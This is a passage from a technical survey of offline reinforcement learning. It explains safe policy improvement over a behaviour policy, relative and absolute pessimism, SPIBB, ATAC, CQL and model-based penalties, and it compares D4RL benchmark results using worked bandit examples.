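| PRO-RL with a cap | The comparison policy, within the cap | The capped versions of v_α and w_α | N^(−1/6) |
| PRO-RL with α = 0 | Every policy's states, all of which π* must visit | Optimal values and w* | N^(−1/2) |
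| CORAL | π* | Optimal values, w*, a function u for every w, and the dynamics or a fourth function for every u | N^(−1/2) |
| A-Crab | The comparison policy, by second moment | Q^π for every candidate and the comparison policy's density ratio | N^(−1/2) |

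## When the learned policy is guaranteed to improve on the behaviour policy

A policy that comes close to the best covered policy may still be worse than the policy it replaces. In the three-arm log, the pessimistic rule picks A and earns 0.6, while the behaviour policy earns 0.609. A hospital that changed its treatments on this advice would make its patients slightly worse off.

### Not much worse, and strictly better

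Safe policy improvement allows a loss of up to ζ relative to the behaviour policy π_β, so ζ = 0 guarantees no loss and a negative ζ guarantees a strict gain. Keeping π_β achieves ζ = 0 without any data, so a safety guarantee is useful only if the method also improves the policy when the logged data are sufficient.

Pessimism provides the weakest of these guarantees almost automatically. If π_β alone generated the log, its concentrability coefficient is 1, so every guarantee against covered policies applies to it. In a bandit, the loss against π_β is at most twice the average penalty of the arms that π_β plays:

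J(π_β) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 × sum over a of μ(a)b(a) ≤ √(2|A| log(2|A|/δ)/N).

The last expression treats each arm's share of the log as exactly μ(a). It contains no coverage coefficient, because π_β rarely plays the arms with large penalties. For the three-arm log, the middle expression is 0.128, so the theory guarantees a return of at least 0.481. With 100,000 records, the possible loss is below 0.02.

If several policies generated the log, a policy that contributed a tenth of the records has a coefficient of at most 10. The guarantee relative to that policy is weaker, but still useful with enough data.

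Strict improvement also requires a better policy π′ that the log covers well enough. Since the pessimistic rule loses at most 2b(π′) against π′, where b(π′) is the average penalty of its arms, it is certain to beat π_β when

J(π′) − J(π_β) > 2b(π′).

In the three-arm log, always choosing B would gain 0.091, but twice its penalty is 0.313. With the same proportions, the log would need about 11,800 records to meet the condition that the gain exceed twice the penalty.

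In a problem with finitely many states, a covered policy better than π_β exists exactly when π_β sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two differ in value under Q^{π_β}. A policy that always takes the better action there, and otherwise copies π_β, is covered and earns more. If the logged actions within each state are equally good, no policy restricted to those actions can beat π_β. So if π_β always takes the same action in each state, an algorithm can improve on it only by extrapolating to other actions, as in the dosing problem.

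### Improvement without covering the optimal policy

This condition does not involve the optimal policy. An algorithm can sometimes guarantee a smaller loss than the behaviour policy's even if C* is infinite. A bandit with three arms shows this, contrary to the claim in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) that no algorithm can do so.

Suppose two arms with means 0.7 and 0.3 each make up half of the log, which has no records of a third arm with mean 0.9. C* is infinite because the best arm is missing. The behaviour policy earns 0.5 on average. With 60 records of each logged arm and δ = 0.05, the penalty is just under 0.2. With probability at least 95 percent, the pessimistic rule therefore loses less than 0.4 compared with the 0.7 arm, so it can't pick the 0.3 arm. It doesn't pick the untried arm either, because that arm's lower bound is −1. It picks the 0.7 arm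 and earns 0.2 more on average than the behaviour policy.

Rawat attributes the statement to Rashidinejad and colleagues, but it contradicts their guarantee for comparison arms other than the best. An infinite C* does rule out a guarantee of near-optimality, because the log has no data on the untried arm's value.

The distinction matters because C* is infinite if the optimal policy visits, even rarely, a state-action pair that is missing from the log. Most large logs are missing such a pair, but a policy learned from them can still improve on the behaviour policy.

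### Return, regret and gain over the behaviour policy

The pessimistic rule dropped the behaviour policy π_β in the three-arm log because it compares lower bounds on return. The lower bound is 0.548 for always playing A and 0.547 for π_β, which sometimes plays the less certain arms. The rule therefore chooses the policy that always plays A, even though it is slightly worse than π_β.

This comparison ignores the fact that the two policies have most of their uncertainty in common. Both play A at least 90 percent of the time, so if A is worse than it looks, both suffer. An alternative is to maximise the worst-case gain,

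min over plausible models of [J(π) − J(π_β)],

which evaluates both policies in the same model. Jiang and Xie describe this as pessimism about relative return. The gain of π_β over itself is always zero, so the best worst-case gain is never negative. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as π_β whenever the true model is among the plausible ones.

In a bandit with a separate confidence interval for each arm, this rule moves probability from arm i to arm j only if j's lower bound exceeds i's upper bound. For the three-arm log, the intervals are 0.548 to 0.652 for A, 0.544 to 0.856 for B, and 0 to 1 for C. They all overlap, so the rule keeps π_β.

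Minimising worst-case regret gives yet another answer, because C might be worth 1, and never playing it would then be costly.

| What the rule optimises in the worst case | Choice | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Always A | 0.600 |
| Regret against the best arm | B 65 percent, C 35 percent | 0.526 |
| Gain over π_β | Keep π_β | 0.609 |

All three rules use the same intervals. The regret rule gives the worst arm more than a third of the probability because it weights missed opportunities and losses equally.

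Measuring the gain over π_β can also delay a switch to a better policy. Suppose the log grows in the same proportions and the averages for A and B stay the same. The rule based on return switches to B at about 1,100 records, but the rule based on gain doesn't switch until about 4,300. Between those two log sizes, the rule based on gain earns 0.609 when it could have earned 0.7.

### Certifying a gain from the log

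With ten times the data, maximising the worst-case return and maximising the worst-case gain lead to the same choice. Suppose the log has 9,000 records of A, 980 of B and 20 of C, and that C's average now equals its true mean of 0.2. The lower bounds are 0.584 for A, 0.651 for B and below zero for C. The upper bounds are 0.616 for A and 0.546 for C, both below B's lower bound, so both rules lead to B.

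The log is also enough to certify the improvement, without knowing any true mean. The average logged reward is 0.609, and Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the behaviour policy's value of

0.609 + √(log(1/0.05)/(2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.621.

B's lower bound of 0.651 exceeds this. Each calculation allows a 5 percent chance of error, so both bounds hold with probability at least 90 percent. If each allows 2.5 percent instead, B's lower bound becomes 0.647 and the upper bound it must exceed becomes 0.623, which is enough to establish the gain with 95 percent confidence.

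This works with fewer records than the 11,800 that the earlier condition required. A guarantee made in advance must allow for B's estimate turning out too low by the full penalty. Once the data are in, we know the estimate, so we only need to allow for it being too high.

The certificate depends on the assumptions about the log. In the earlier example with unrecorded severity, it would wrongly approve treatment B.

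### Testing a candidate on separate data

The calculation for the bandit allows for the choice among arms by requiring all the bounds to hold at once. With many candidate policies, another option is to choose on one part of the log and test on the rest. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use this approach. The user sets a minimum return and an error probability δ, and the algorithm then does the following:

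1. Put a fifth of the logged runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate, preferring policies that should pass the test.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's return from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum, and otherwise report that there is no solution.

The algorithm tests only one policy because testing two candidates on the same data could double the error probability. To keep training from overfitting, it can search only mixtures of the initial policy and another policy, and choose the allowed amount of mixing by cross-validation.

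The lower bound uses importance sampling, so a few very large weights can make the average hard to bound. The bound from Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, handles this by cutting off each weighted return X_i at a value c. If X̄_c is the average of the n values after the cut and v is their sample variance, the bound is

X̄_c − 7c log(2/δ)/(3(n−1)) − √(2v log(2/δ)/n).

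The weighted returns are never negative, and capping the largest at a threshold c can only lower their average, so the bound remains valid. A small c limits the effect of extreme values but may lower the average too much. The algorithm uses a twentieth of the test data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

This caution can make the algorithm reject a policy that meets the minimum return. Suppose every reward in the log of 10,000 records is 0 or 1, and the minimum return is 0.609. After both splits, 7,600 records remain, and the bound for always choosing B is about 0.608. The algorithm would report no solution, although the simpler bound for each arm certifies B by a comfortable margin.

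A one-sided t-test on the 8,000 test records would give about 0.653 and accept B. The test assumes the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues compared the methods on a skewed distribution, with 100,000 trials at each sample size from 20 to 2,000. At a permitted error rate of 5 percent, the bound with the cut made no errors, so it is looser than necessary. The t-test's error rate was below 5 percent for small samples and approached 5 percent as the samples grew, while a bootstrap method's error rate stayed near 5 percent throughout. They call algorithms that use either approximation "semi-safe".

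If an organisation repeats the procedure as new data arrive, the chance of ever approving a policy below the minimum in k rounds is at most kδ. With ten rounds at δ = 0.05, that chance could be as high as one half. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the original paper, which gave the bound as 2δ.

### Improving on a baseline state by state

When the log is informative about some states and not others, a test that accepts or rejects a whole policy can miss improvements in the well-covered states. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) instead search for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline, their term for the current policy. They estimate the transition probabilities from the log, bound the error e(s,a) of each estimate, and treat every model within these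 bounds as plausible. The resulting policy can depart from the baseline where the estimated model is accurate and follow the baseline elsewhere.

Evaluating both policies in the same model matters here too. The usual test compares the candidate's lowest plausible return with the baseline's highest, even if no single model produces both. The baseline may therefore fail the test when compared with itself. In the three-arm log, with a separate interval for each arm, always choosing B needs about 5,900 records to pass this test, compared with 4,300 when both policies are evaluated in the same model.

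The best policy may have to randomise. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two plausible models and the returns below, which are not scaled to [0,1].

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| Action 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each action improves on the baseline in one model and only equals it in the other, so neither guarantees a gain. Choosing each with probability one half gains 0.5 in both models. Maximising worst-case return would select action 2, which might gain nothing.

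The loss of their policy against the optimal one is never larger than the baseline's own loss. With rewards in [0,1], it is also at most

(2γ/(1−γ)²) × (average model error under π* + average model error under π_β).

The log therefore needs to support accurate estimates for only these two policies, and it automatically covers π_β if π_β generated the data. If we instead treated the estimated model as correct and optimised the policy in it, the bound would include the model's largest error over all state-action pairs.

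Computation is the main obstacle. Even finding the worst model for a single policy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to exist for the general problem. But if we know exactly what happens when the baseline acts, its return is the same in every plausible model. Maximising the worst-case gain over the baseline is then the same as maximising the worst-case return, which takes polynomial time.

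Petrik and colleagues propose an approximate algorithm that treats the errors for the baseline's actions as zero. This is reasonable if the baseline produced a large log, since those actions then have the most data. But the guarantee depends on that assumption, and states that the baseline rarely visits may have few records even of its own actions.

### Changing only well-recorded decisions

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduces a simpler method, SPIBB, which treats a state-action pair as uncertain if it has at most N∧ records. For uncertain pairs, the new policy keeps the behaviour policy's probabilities. In each state, it gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among the actions with more than N∧ records. The algorithm then re-estimates the values and repeats this step until the policy stops changing.

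In the three-arm log, the outcome depends heavily on the threshold:

| N∧ | Uncertain arms | New policy | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Always C | 0.200 |
| 50 | C | B 99.8 percent, C 0.2 percent | 0.699 |
| 100 | B and C | Same as π_β | 0.609 |

With a threshold of 50, the learned policy must play C exactly as often as the behaviour policy does. C's inflated estimate then does no harm, because any error about C cancels when we compare the two policies. With a threshold of 100, B also counts as uncertain, and the learned policy is identical to the behaviour policy. The threshold must be high enough for safety but low enough to allow an improvement.

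A variant lets the algorithm lower the probability of uncertain actions but not raise it. If C's average were 0.2, this variant would stop playing C. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) says the variant performs better empirically than the original, which is the version with the safety proof.

The SPIBB theorem shows how the estimated gain offsets uncertainty. Let Ĵ be the return in the model estimated from the log and V_max an upper limit on any return, here 1/(1−γ). The guaranteed ζ, as Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, state it, is

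ζ = (4V_max/(1−γ)) × √((2/N∧) × log(2S|A|2^S/δ)) − [Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π_β)].

If the estimated gain exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem certifies a strict improvement. If we don't count on any gain in advance, the threshold needed for a given ζ is

N∧ = (32V_max²/(ζ²(1−γ)²)) × log(2S|A|2^S/δ).

SPIBB requires four times as many records per pair as an earlier result for a method without the fallback to π_β, but only for the pairs where it changes the policy. The earlier result requires enough records for every pair.

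The factor 2^S comes from bounding the error in a whole distribution over S possible next states. Its logarithm grows in proportion to S, and so does the threshold. Wienhöft and colleagues avoid this growth by replacing each transition with a chain of yes-or-no draws. The first draw determines whether the next state is s₁. If not, the next draw determines whether it is s₂, and so on. Every draw has only two outcomes, so 2² replaces 2^S. The chains add many artificial states, at most S²|A| in total, but this number enters only through its logarithm. The term becomes log(8S²|A|²/δ). (The later paper by Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, prints the resulting threshold with ζ in place of ζ², apparently a misprint.)

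The artificial states appear only in the proof, so SPIBB doesn't change. With two outcomes per draw, a tighter bound based on the beta distribution can also replace the general inequality.

The following thresholds are for gridworlds, simple test problems in which an agent moves between the cells of a grid. They assume four moves, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a permitted loss of one tenth of the highest possible return.

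| Bound | Records per pair, 25 cells | Records per pair, 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Original SPIBB | 8.2 million | 226 million |
| Two outcomes per draw | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |
| Two outcomes, beta distribution | 3.3 million | 5.6 million |

The improvement is large for big grids, but even the best of these thresholds requires far more data than most logs contain. In practice, researchers choose the threshold by experiment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* uses N∧ = 10, the best compromise in its experiments. At that threshold, the first term of the original theorem would be about 90 times the highest possible return in the 25-cell grid. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think the method is safe at such thresholds, though it may well be.

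### Sharing data between similar decisions

Knowledge of the environment's structure can make up for missing records. In many gridworlds, the probability of slipping is the same for every move in every cell. If 1,000 records are spread evenly over 100 state-action pairs, SPIBB has ten records for each pair, while an algorithm that assumes a shared slip probability can estimate it from all 1,000.

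Engelen and colleagues extend SPIBB to use knowledge of which state-action pairs share the same transition probabilities. The user supplies a model that marks these pairs without giving the probabilities. The algorithm pools the records of matching pairs to estimate the probabilities and to decide whether a pair has passed the threshold. Pooling can only shrink the set of uncertain pairs, and the original proof still applies.

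Before looking at any data, the algorithm also removes actions that cannot be optimal. For each action, it calculates a best case, in which every random transition leads to the best possible next state, and a worst case, in which every transition leads to the worst. It can discard any action whose best case is below another action's worst case. A slower method works directly with the formulas for the transition probabilities and can rule out more actions.

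In experiments, these techniques reduced the data needed for the same guarantee by several orders of magnitude. That guarantee holds only if the supplied structure is correct. For example, if the floor is more slippery in one corner of the grid, pooling hides the difference, and the algorithm treats a wrong estimate as more reliable because the count is larger.

### Relative pessimism with value functions

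Counting records doesn't work when most states appear only once. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend pessimism about the gain over π_β to general function classes. Their algorithm, ATAC, the predecessor of A-Crab, compares a candidate's actions with the logged ones in the logged states. For a policy π and a value estimate f, let

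G(π,f) = E_μ[f(s,π) − f(s,a)].

This is the average amount by which f rates the candidate's actions above the logged actions. ATAC has two parts:

- For each policy π, the critic finds the function f_π in F that minimises G(π,f) + βE_μ[e_f²], where e_f is the Bellman error under π.
- The actor chooses the policy π̂ in Π that maximises G(π,f_π).

The weight β determines how much the fit to the log matters, so a smaller β means more pessimism.

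ATAC is safe for every β ≥ 0 when data are unlimited. The proof starts from the three-part equation for the loss. Taking f = Q^π removes both Bellman-error terms and leaves

(1−γ)(J(π) − J(π_β)) = G(π,Q^π).

Q^π has zero Bellman error, and f_π minimises the critic's objective, so

G(π,f_π) ≤ G(π,f_π) + βE_μ[e_f²] ≤ G(π,Q^π) = (1−γ)(J(π) − J(π_β)),

where e_f in the middle is the Bellman error of f_π. The actor therefore maximises a lower bound on the gain. For π_β, the bound is exactly zero whatever the critic chooses, because the candidate's actions and the logged actions have the same distribution. The maximum is then at least zero, and J(π̂) ≥ J(π_β).

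The argument requires F to contain Q^π for every candidate policy π, Π to contain π_β, and π_β alone to have generated the log. It does not depend on the size of β or require an accurate critic. Bellman completeness is unnecessary for safety, but ATAC needs it to compete with other covered policies.

### The range of safe penalty weights

In a bandit, we can work out the effect of β exactly. If F contains all functions and the limits on f do not bind, the actor's objective is

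estimated gain over π_β − (1/(2β)) × sum over a of μ(a)(π(a)/μ(a) − 1)².

The sum is the χ²-divergence between the candidate and the behaviour policy. The table applies this to the original three-arm log, where C has a misleading average of 1.0.

| β | A | B | C | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.8% | 0.2% | 0.609 |
| 10 | 80.5% | 18.6% | 1.0% | 0.615 |
| 100 | 0% | 92.1% | 7.9% | 0.661 |
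| 1,000 | 0% | 39.2% | 60.8% | 0.396 |

The learned policy beats π_β for every positive β up to about 275, and its return peaks at β ≈ 94. Beyond 275, the penalty is too weak to keep the policy away from C. At β = 0, ATAC does not use the rewards and imitates the behaviour policy, because any departure from it would be worse under some function in F.

Cheng and colleagues compare this with absolute pessimism, in which the critic lowers the candidate's predicted return instead of its predicted gain. In the three-arm log with f limited to [0,1], the two versions make the same choice when β is above about 1.5. Below that, the absolute critic can reduce a prediction to zero but no further. The policy can then give more probability to an arm whose prediction is already zero without further loss, and it loses least by doing this with C. At β = 0.5, the absolute version plays C about 70 percent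 of the time and has a return of 0.325. At β = 0, every policy has a predicted return of zero, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

With a finite log, safety holds up to an error. If D = log(|F||Π|/δ), the loss against π_β is at most of order

(1/(1−γ)²) × √(D/N) + βD/((1−γ)³N),

plus any error from imperfect optimisation. The bound goes to zero as long as β grows more slowly than N. The Bellman-error terms that normally require coverage cancel when the comparison policy is π_β. Competing with any other covered policy is more demanding. For that, Cheng and colleagues set β in proportion to N^(2/3), which gives the N^(−1/3) rate mentioned earlier.

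The wide safe range matters because β cannot be chosen reliably from the log alone. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting at β = 0 and raising it gradually, deploying each new policy, until performance drops. The steps must be small. In the three-arm example, raising β from 100 to 1,000 in one step would replace a policy worth 0.661 with one worth 0.396. The deployments also collect new data, so the procedure is no longer purely offline.

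The assumption that Π contains π_β can fail too. ATAC did not improve on the behaviour policy in robot-control datasets based on human demonstrations, even with a well-tuned β, and neither did the other algorithms tested alongside it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the demonstrators' choices depended on earlier events missing from the recorded state, in which case no policy in Π could reproduce their behaviour. An organisation has the same problem if its staff rely on information missing from the log, because a learned policy that uses only the recorded state may be unable even to match them.

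## Conservative deep learning algorithms and their experiments

ATAC's safety proof assumes that the critic and the actor each solve their optimisation problem exactly, but neural networks solve these problems only approximately. Practical algorithms therefore approximate pessimism with a penalty that a network can compute, and most of their theorems apply to an idealised version of the code.

### The CQL penalty

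Conservative Q-learning (CQL), by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds one term to the usual fit of a value function. With states drawn from the log, each update minimises

α × (average Q under π − average Q under π_β) + ½ × (mean squared gap between Q and its target).

The first term pushes down the values of actions that the learned policy π prefers and pushes up the values of logged actions. With a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

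Q(s,a) = target − α × (π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1).

An action that π takes more often than π_β loses value in proportion to the ratio, and an action that π takes less often gains at most α. A single estimate may therefore be too high. The average over π's actions still falls, by α × D(s), where

D(s) = sum over a of π(a|s) × (π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1)

is the χ²-divergence between the two policies in state s. If α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, this average is a lower bound on the policy's value in every logged state.

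In a bandit, CQL has the same objective as ATAC with α = 1/(2β), so the earlier results for the three-arm log also apply to CQL. At α = 0.005, for example, the policy earns 0.661, but CQL predicts 0.670. The policy is good, but this α is slightly too small for the prediction to be a valid lower bound.

### Reading CQL's safety bound

CQL comes with a safe policy improvement theorem, which limits the loss against π_β to ζ. Here π_β stands for the action frequencies in the log. For rewards in [0,1],

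ζ = 2 × (C_r/(1−γ) + γC_T/(1−γ)²) × E[√(|A|/N(s)) × √(D(s)+1)] − [Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π_β)].

The expectation is over the states that π̂ visits in the model estimated from the log, N(s) is the number of records of state s, and Ĵ is the return in that model.

C_r and C_T set the size of the errors in estimated rewards and transitions. These errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the count. Transition errors matter far more over long horizons. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier on C_T is 9,900, while the multiplier on C_r is 100. The factor √(D(s)+1) is the square root of the second moment of the action ratio. It equals 1 when π̂ matches the behaviour policy and grows as π̂ moves towards actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes.

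The last bracket is the estimated gain, which is at least α/(1−γ) times the average of D(s). A larger α pulls π̂ towards π_β, and D(s) then shrinks faster than α grows, so raising α does not necessarily make ζ smaller. The table gives the values for the three-arm log, with δ = 0.05 and C_r from Hoeffding's inequality.

| α | Error term | Estimated gain | ζ | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.169 | 0 | 0.169 | 0 |
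| 0.05 | 0.179 | 0.012 | 0.167 | 0.006 |
| 0.005 | 0.581 | 0.113 | 0.468 | 0.052 |
| 0.0005 | 2.314 | 0.272 | 2.042 | −0.213 |

No α makes ζ negative here. Even a policy identical to π_β has a ζ of 0.169, because the errors of the two policies do not cancel in this bound, although they do under relative pessimism.

The theorem guarantees almost nothing when counts are small. If every state appears once, the reward part of the error term alone is more than three times the highest possible return, so any policy satisfies the inequality. The proof uses a large finite number in place of the missing count for state-action pairs with no records. The proof also assumes that every action has a positive frequency in every logged state, which a log of continuous actions can't satisfy.

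The bound becomes useful with enough data. If the three-arm log kept the same proportions as it grew and all its averages were accurate, ζ at α = 0.005 would turn negative at about 35,500 records, whereas the direct certificate for arm B worked with 10,000.

The deep version of CQL departs further from the theorem. It replaces the average under π with a soft maximum over all actions, and lowering one action's value in a network also changes the values of others. Still, when Kumar and colleagues compared predicted and actual returns on three tasks, CQL underestimated the returns on all three, while the other methods tended to overestimate them.

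### Penalties inside a learned model

Model-based methods learn the environment's dynamics from the log and train a policy in that model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the model's reward:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a),

where u(s,a) is an upper limit on the total error in the predicted probabilities of the next state. No value function exceeds 1/(1−γ), so an error of u changes the expected next value by at most u/(1−γ). Setting λ = γ/(1−γ) therefore makes the penalised return a lower bound on the true one. The usual argument then gives, for every policy π,

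J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ × (expected discounted sum of u along π's path in the model).

For π = π_β the sum should be small, since the model learned from that policy's data. As with other forms of absolute pessimism, this allows some loss.

At γ = 0.99 the theory's λ is 99, so a model error of 0.01 cancels almost all of the highest possible reward. In practice users set λ by hand, and u is the largest standard deviation that any network in a small group predicts for the next state. Yu and colleagues say that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It mostly measures randomness in the outcome rather than uncertainty from missing data, and *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classifies it as *aleatoric*. An action that leads to one of two states with equal probability therefore keeps a large penalty even after a million records,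 and an action nobody has tried may get a small one.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard boundary. If the model's error at a state-action pair is not provably small, taking that action leads to an absorbing state with the lowest reward. The paper's theorem limits how much worse the learned policy can be than the behaviour policy π_β. The limit is the planner's own error plus a term that vanishes as the log grows. The theorem requires on the order of 1/d_min² runs, where d_min is the behaviour policy's smallest positive occupancy. If the rarest pair takes up 0.1 percent of the time, that is about a million runs, ignoring constants. In place of a provable error bound, the code trains four networks and treats a pair as known when their predictions differ by less than a threshold tuned by the user, so a pair can count as known when the networks agree on a wrong prediction.

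Both designs are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off simulated runs in unreliable regions and proves that this is equivalent to planning in a MOReL-style model.

A policy trained with a model can sometimes outperform every run in the log. Yu and colleagues took logs of a simulated four-legged robot running forward and changed the reward to favour running at a 30-degree angle. Under the new reward, the logged runs averaged 867 and the best scored 2,312. MOPO scored 2,531, while the same method without the penalty scored 14.

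### Staying close to the behaviour policy

A simpler approach leaves the value estimate alone and charges the policy for departing from the log, usually by maximising

average of Q(s,a) under π − α × KL(π‖π_β).

Jiang and Xie object that this controls only the ratio of action probabilities at each step, and these ratios multiply over a run. If a policy makes the logged action 1.5 times as likely at every step, its KL divergence from π_β is at most 0.41 per step, but a 20-step run can be 3,325 times as likely as under π_β. The logarithm also grows too slowly to rule out rare actions, as arm C showed.

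Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) propose a more cautious method in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*. Most algorithms alternate between evaluating the current policy and improving it. Their one-step method evaluates only the behaviour policy and improves on it once. Because the log contains the behaviour policy's own next actions, the evaluation involves no distribution shift.

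In the earlier two-step example, two lucky records of action b led the greedy learner to choose state Y. A one-step learner values Y at the average of its 102 records, 0.51, which is below X's 0.6, so it correctly chooses X without any penalty. But this averaging also makes it miss improvements that require changing two decisions together. If Y had 100 records of action a, worth 0.1, and 100 of action b, worth 0.9, the one-step learner would value Y at 0.5 and still choose X.

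### Benchmark results by type of log

Most of these methods have published results on *D4RL* (2020), a collection of logs. It scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The table averages the published scores over three simulated robots (halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d). "Medium" logs come from one partly trained policy, "replay" logs contain everything recorded while training such a policy, and "medium-expert" logs add expert runs to medium ones. Behaviour cloning imitates the log by supervised learning, so its score roughly approximates the behaviour policy's score.

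| Log | CQL | MOPO | MOReL | One-step with KL | Cloning, 2020 | Cloning, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.7 | 20.2 | 38.8 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Medium | 60.5 | 29.4 | 71.8 | 74.8 | 23.9 | 54.0 |
| Replay | 40.5 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 20.5 | 26.7 |
| Medium-expert | 90.7 | 43.9 | 85.9 | 102.2 | 53.0 | 67.3 |

The 2020 cloning scores are those in the CQL paper, and the 2021 scores are Brandfonbrener and colleagues' own. The choice between them matters a great deal. On medium logs CQL beats the first by 37 points and the second by 6.5, so much of its apparent improvement came from a weak baseline. (Different versions of the datasets may explain part of the gap.)

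MOPO scores below the 2021 cloning results on both medium and medium-expert logs. On hopper's medium-expert log it scored 23.7, while cloning scored 111.9 in the same paper. The theoretical guarantee of little loss relative to the behaviour policy evidently did not carry over to the heuristic penalty. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance from logs that contain it.

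CQL's clearest advantage is on logs that mix very different policies. When an expert supplied half of the data and a random policy the rest, CQL's average score was 98, compared with 4 for behaviour cloning and 22 for the best earlier method on each robot. This fits the theory well, because the expert's coverage coefficient in such a log is only about 2, while a method that stays close to the average logged behaviour stays close to a poor policy.

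Conservative algorithms did less well on human demonstrations. The CQL paper reports that only CQL variants improved on behaviour cloning in tasks with a simulated robotic hand, but in its table, cloning outscored the better CQL variant on one pen-handling log, 56.9 to 40.3. Cheng and colleagues report that ATAC consistently outperformed the leading methods on a range of D4RL control tasks, though it did not improve on the behaviour policy when trained on human demonstrations.

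Kidambi and colleagues provide a more direct test of improvement because they report the logging policy's approximate value. They also repeat the experiment with logs of the same size from an untrained policy.

| Robot | Partly trained logging policy | MOReL from its log | MOReL from a random log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | about 1,000 | 3,642 | 2,354 |
| Halfcheetah | about 4,000 | 6,028 | 2,698 |
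| Walker2d | about 1,000 | 3,709 | 1,290 |
| Ant | about 1,000 | 3,663 | 1,001 |

The learned policy beat the partly trained one by a wide margin on every robot. Policies learned from the random logs were much worse, so in these tasks records of near-good behaviour were more useful than the same number of random ones.

Later comparisons changed the ranking. *CORL* (2022), a library of re-implemented algorithms, found ReBRAC, IQL and AWAC the most competitive on average. All three keep the policy close to logged actions in some way, without using CQL's penalty.

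### Noisy logs and wrong rewards

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares the two methods in theory and in experiments on robotic manipulation, mazes and Atari games. Offline learning from sufficiently noisy, suboptimal data can beat cloning from expert data, especially when tasks are long. Offline learning can also do better on expert data alone if the environment has suitable properties, and sparse rewards favour it. Noise helps because it adds alternative actions to the log, while a perfect expert's log has no examples of how to recover from a mistake.

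An algorithm can score well without learning from the rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that agents trained on many benchmark logs performed well even when every reward was set to zero or had its sign reversed.

MOReL's construction shows how offline learning can be robust to badly specified rewards. If every known state-action pair gives zero reward and the absorbing state gives a negative reward forever, any policy that never leaves the known region is optimal. In many robot logs, runs end when the robot falls, so long runs are also good runs, and a policy that stays within the data for as long as possible keeps the robot upright. This robustness depends on both pessimism and this bias in the log. It also weakens benchmark scores as evidence that an algorithm can distinguish good logged decisions from bad ones.

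### Value estimates or policy extraction

An algorithm can fail because its value estimates are wrong or because it turns good estimates into a poor policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison of these two problems. On hopper's medium log, their one-step method with a KL penalty scored 83.3, while the iterative version, which must evaluate policies other than π_β, scored 54.2. They attribute such shortfalls to distribution shift and to repeatedly optimising against the same errors. On halfcheetah's random log, the iterative version did better, scoring 16.3 against 6.9. A random policy covers many actions, so further steps have more to gain and evaluating the resulting policies is less risky.

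The choice of policy extraction method made almost as much difference, and no method was best in every case. With the one-step estimate of the behaviour policy's values, replacing the KL penalty with weighted imitation lowered the hopper score from 83.3 to 56.7, but raised it from 71.0 to 94.1 on the replay log.

More expressive policies seem to help on some tasks. In *Diffusion Actor-Critic* (2024), a method whose policy generates actions by gradually removing noise averaged 72.6 on two robotic-hand logs, against 31.2 for CQL, but the two were level at about 50 on one kitchen task. The two methods also learn values differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy.

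Theory had not settled the matter by 2025 either. Version-space pessimism can search any class of policies, but not efficiently. The efficient algorithms, PSPI and PEVI, choose actions separately in each state. Jiang and Xie explain that a network policy must trade off errors between states, so a policy that looks best on average over the log may do badly in the states that the comparison policy visits, even if the log covers them. They describe efficient learning with a separate policy class as an open problem, which suggests that better pessimism alone would not be enough.

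### Choosing the penalty without a test

Every method in this section has a setting that controls caution, and most published scores come from settings that researchers chose by running policies in the simulator. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six values of this setting for each algorithm. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* warns that one competitor's published scores rely on choosing the best model online, which makes direct comparison unfair. *CORL* reports both the last and the best score of each training run, since a user without a simulator can't know when to stop. Scores selected using a simulator overstate what a hospital could expect, because it doesn't have one.

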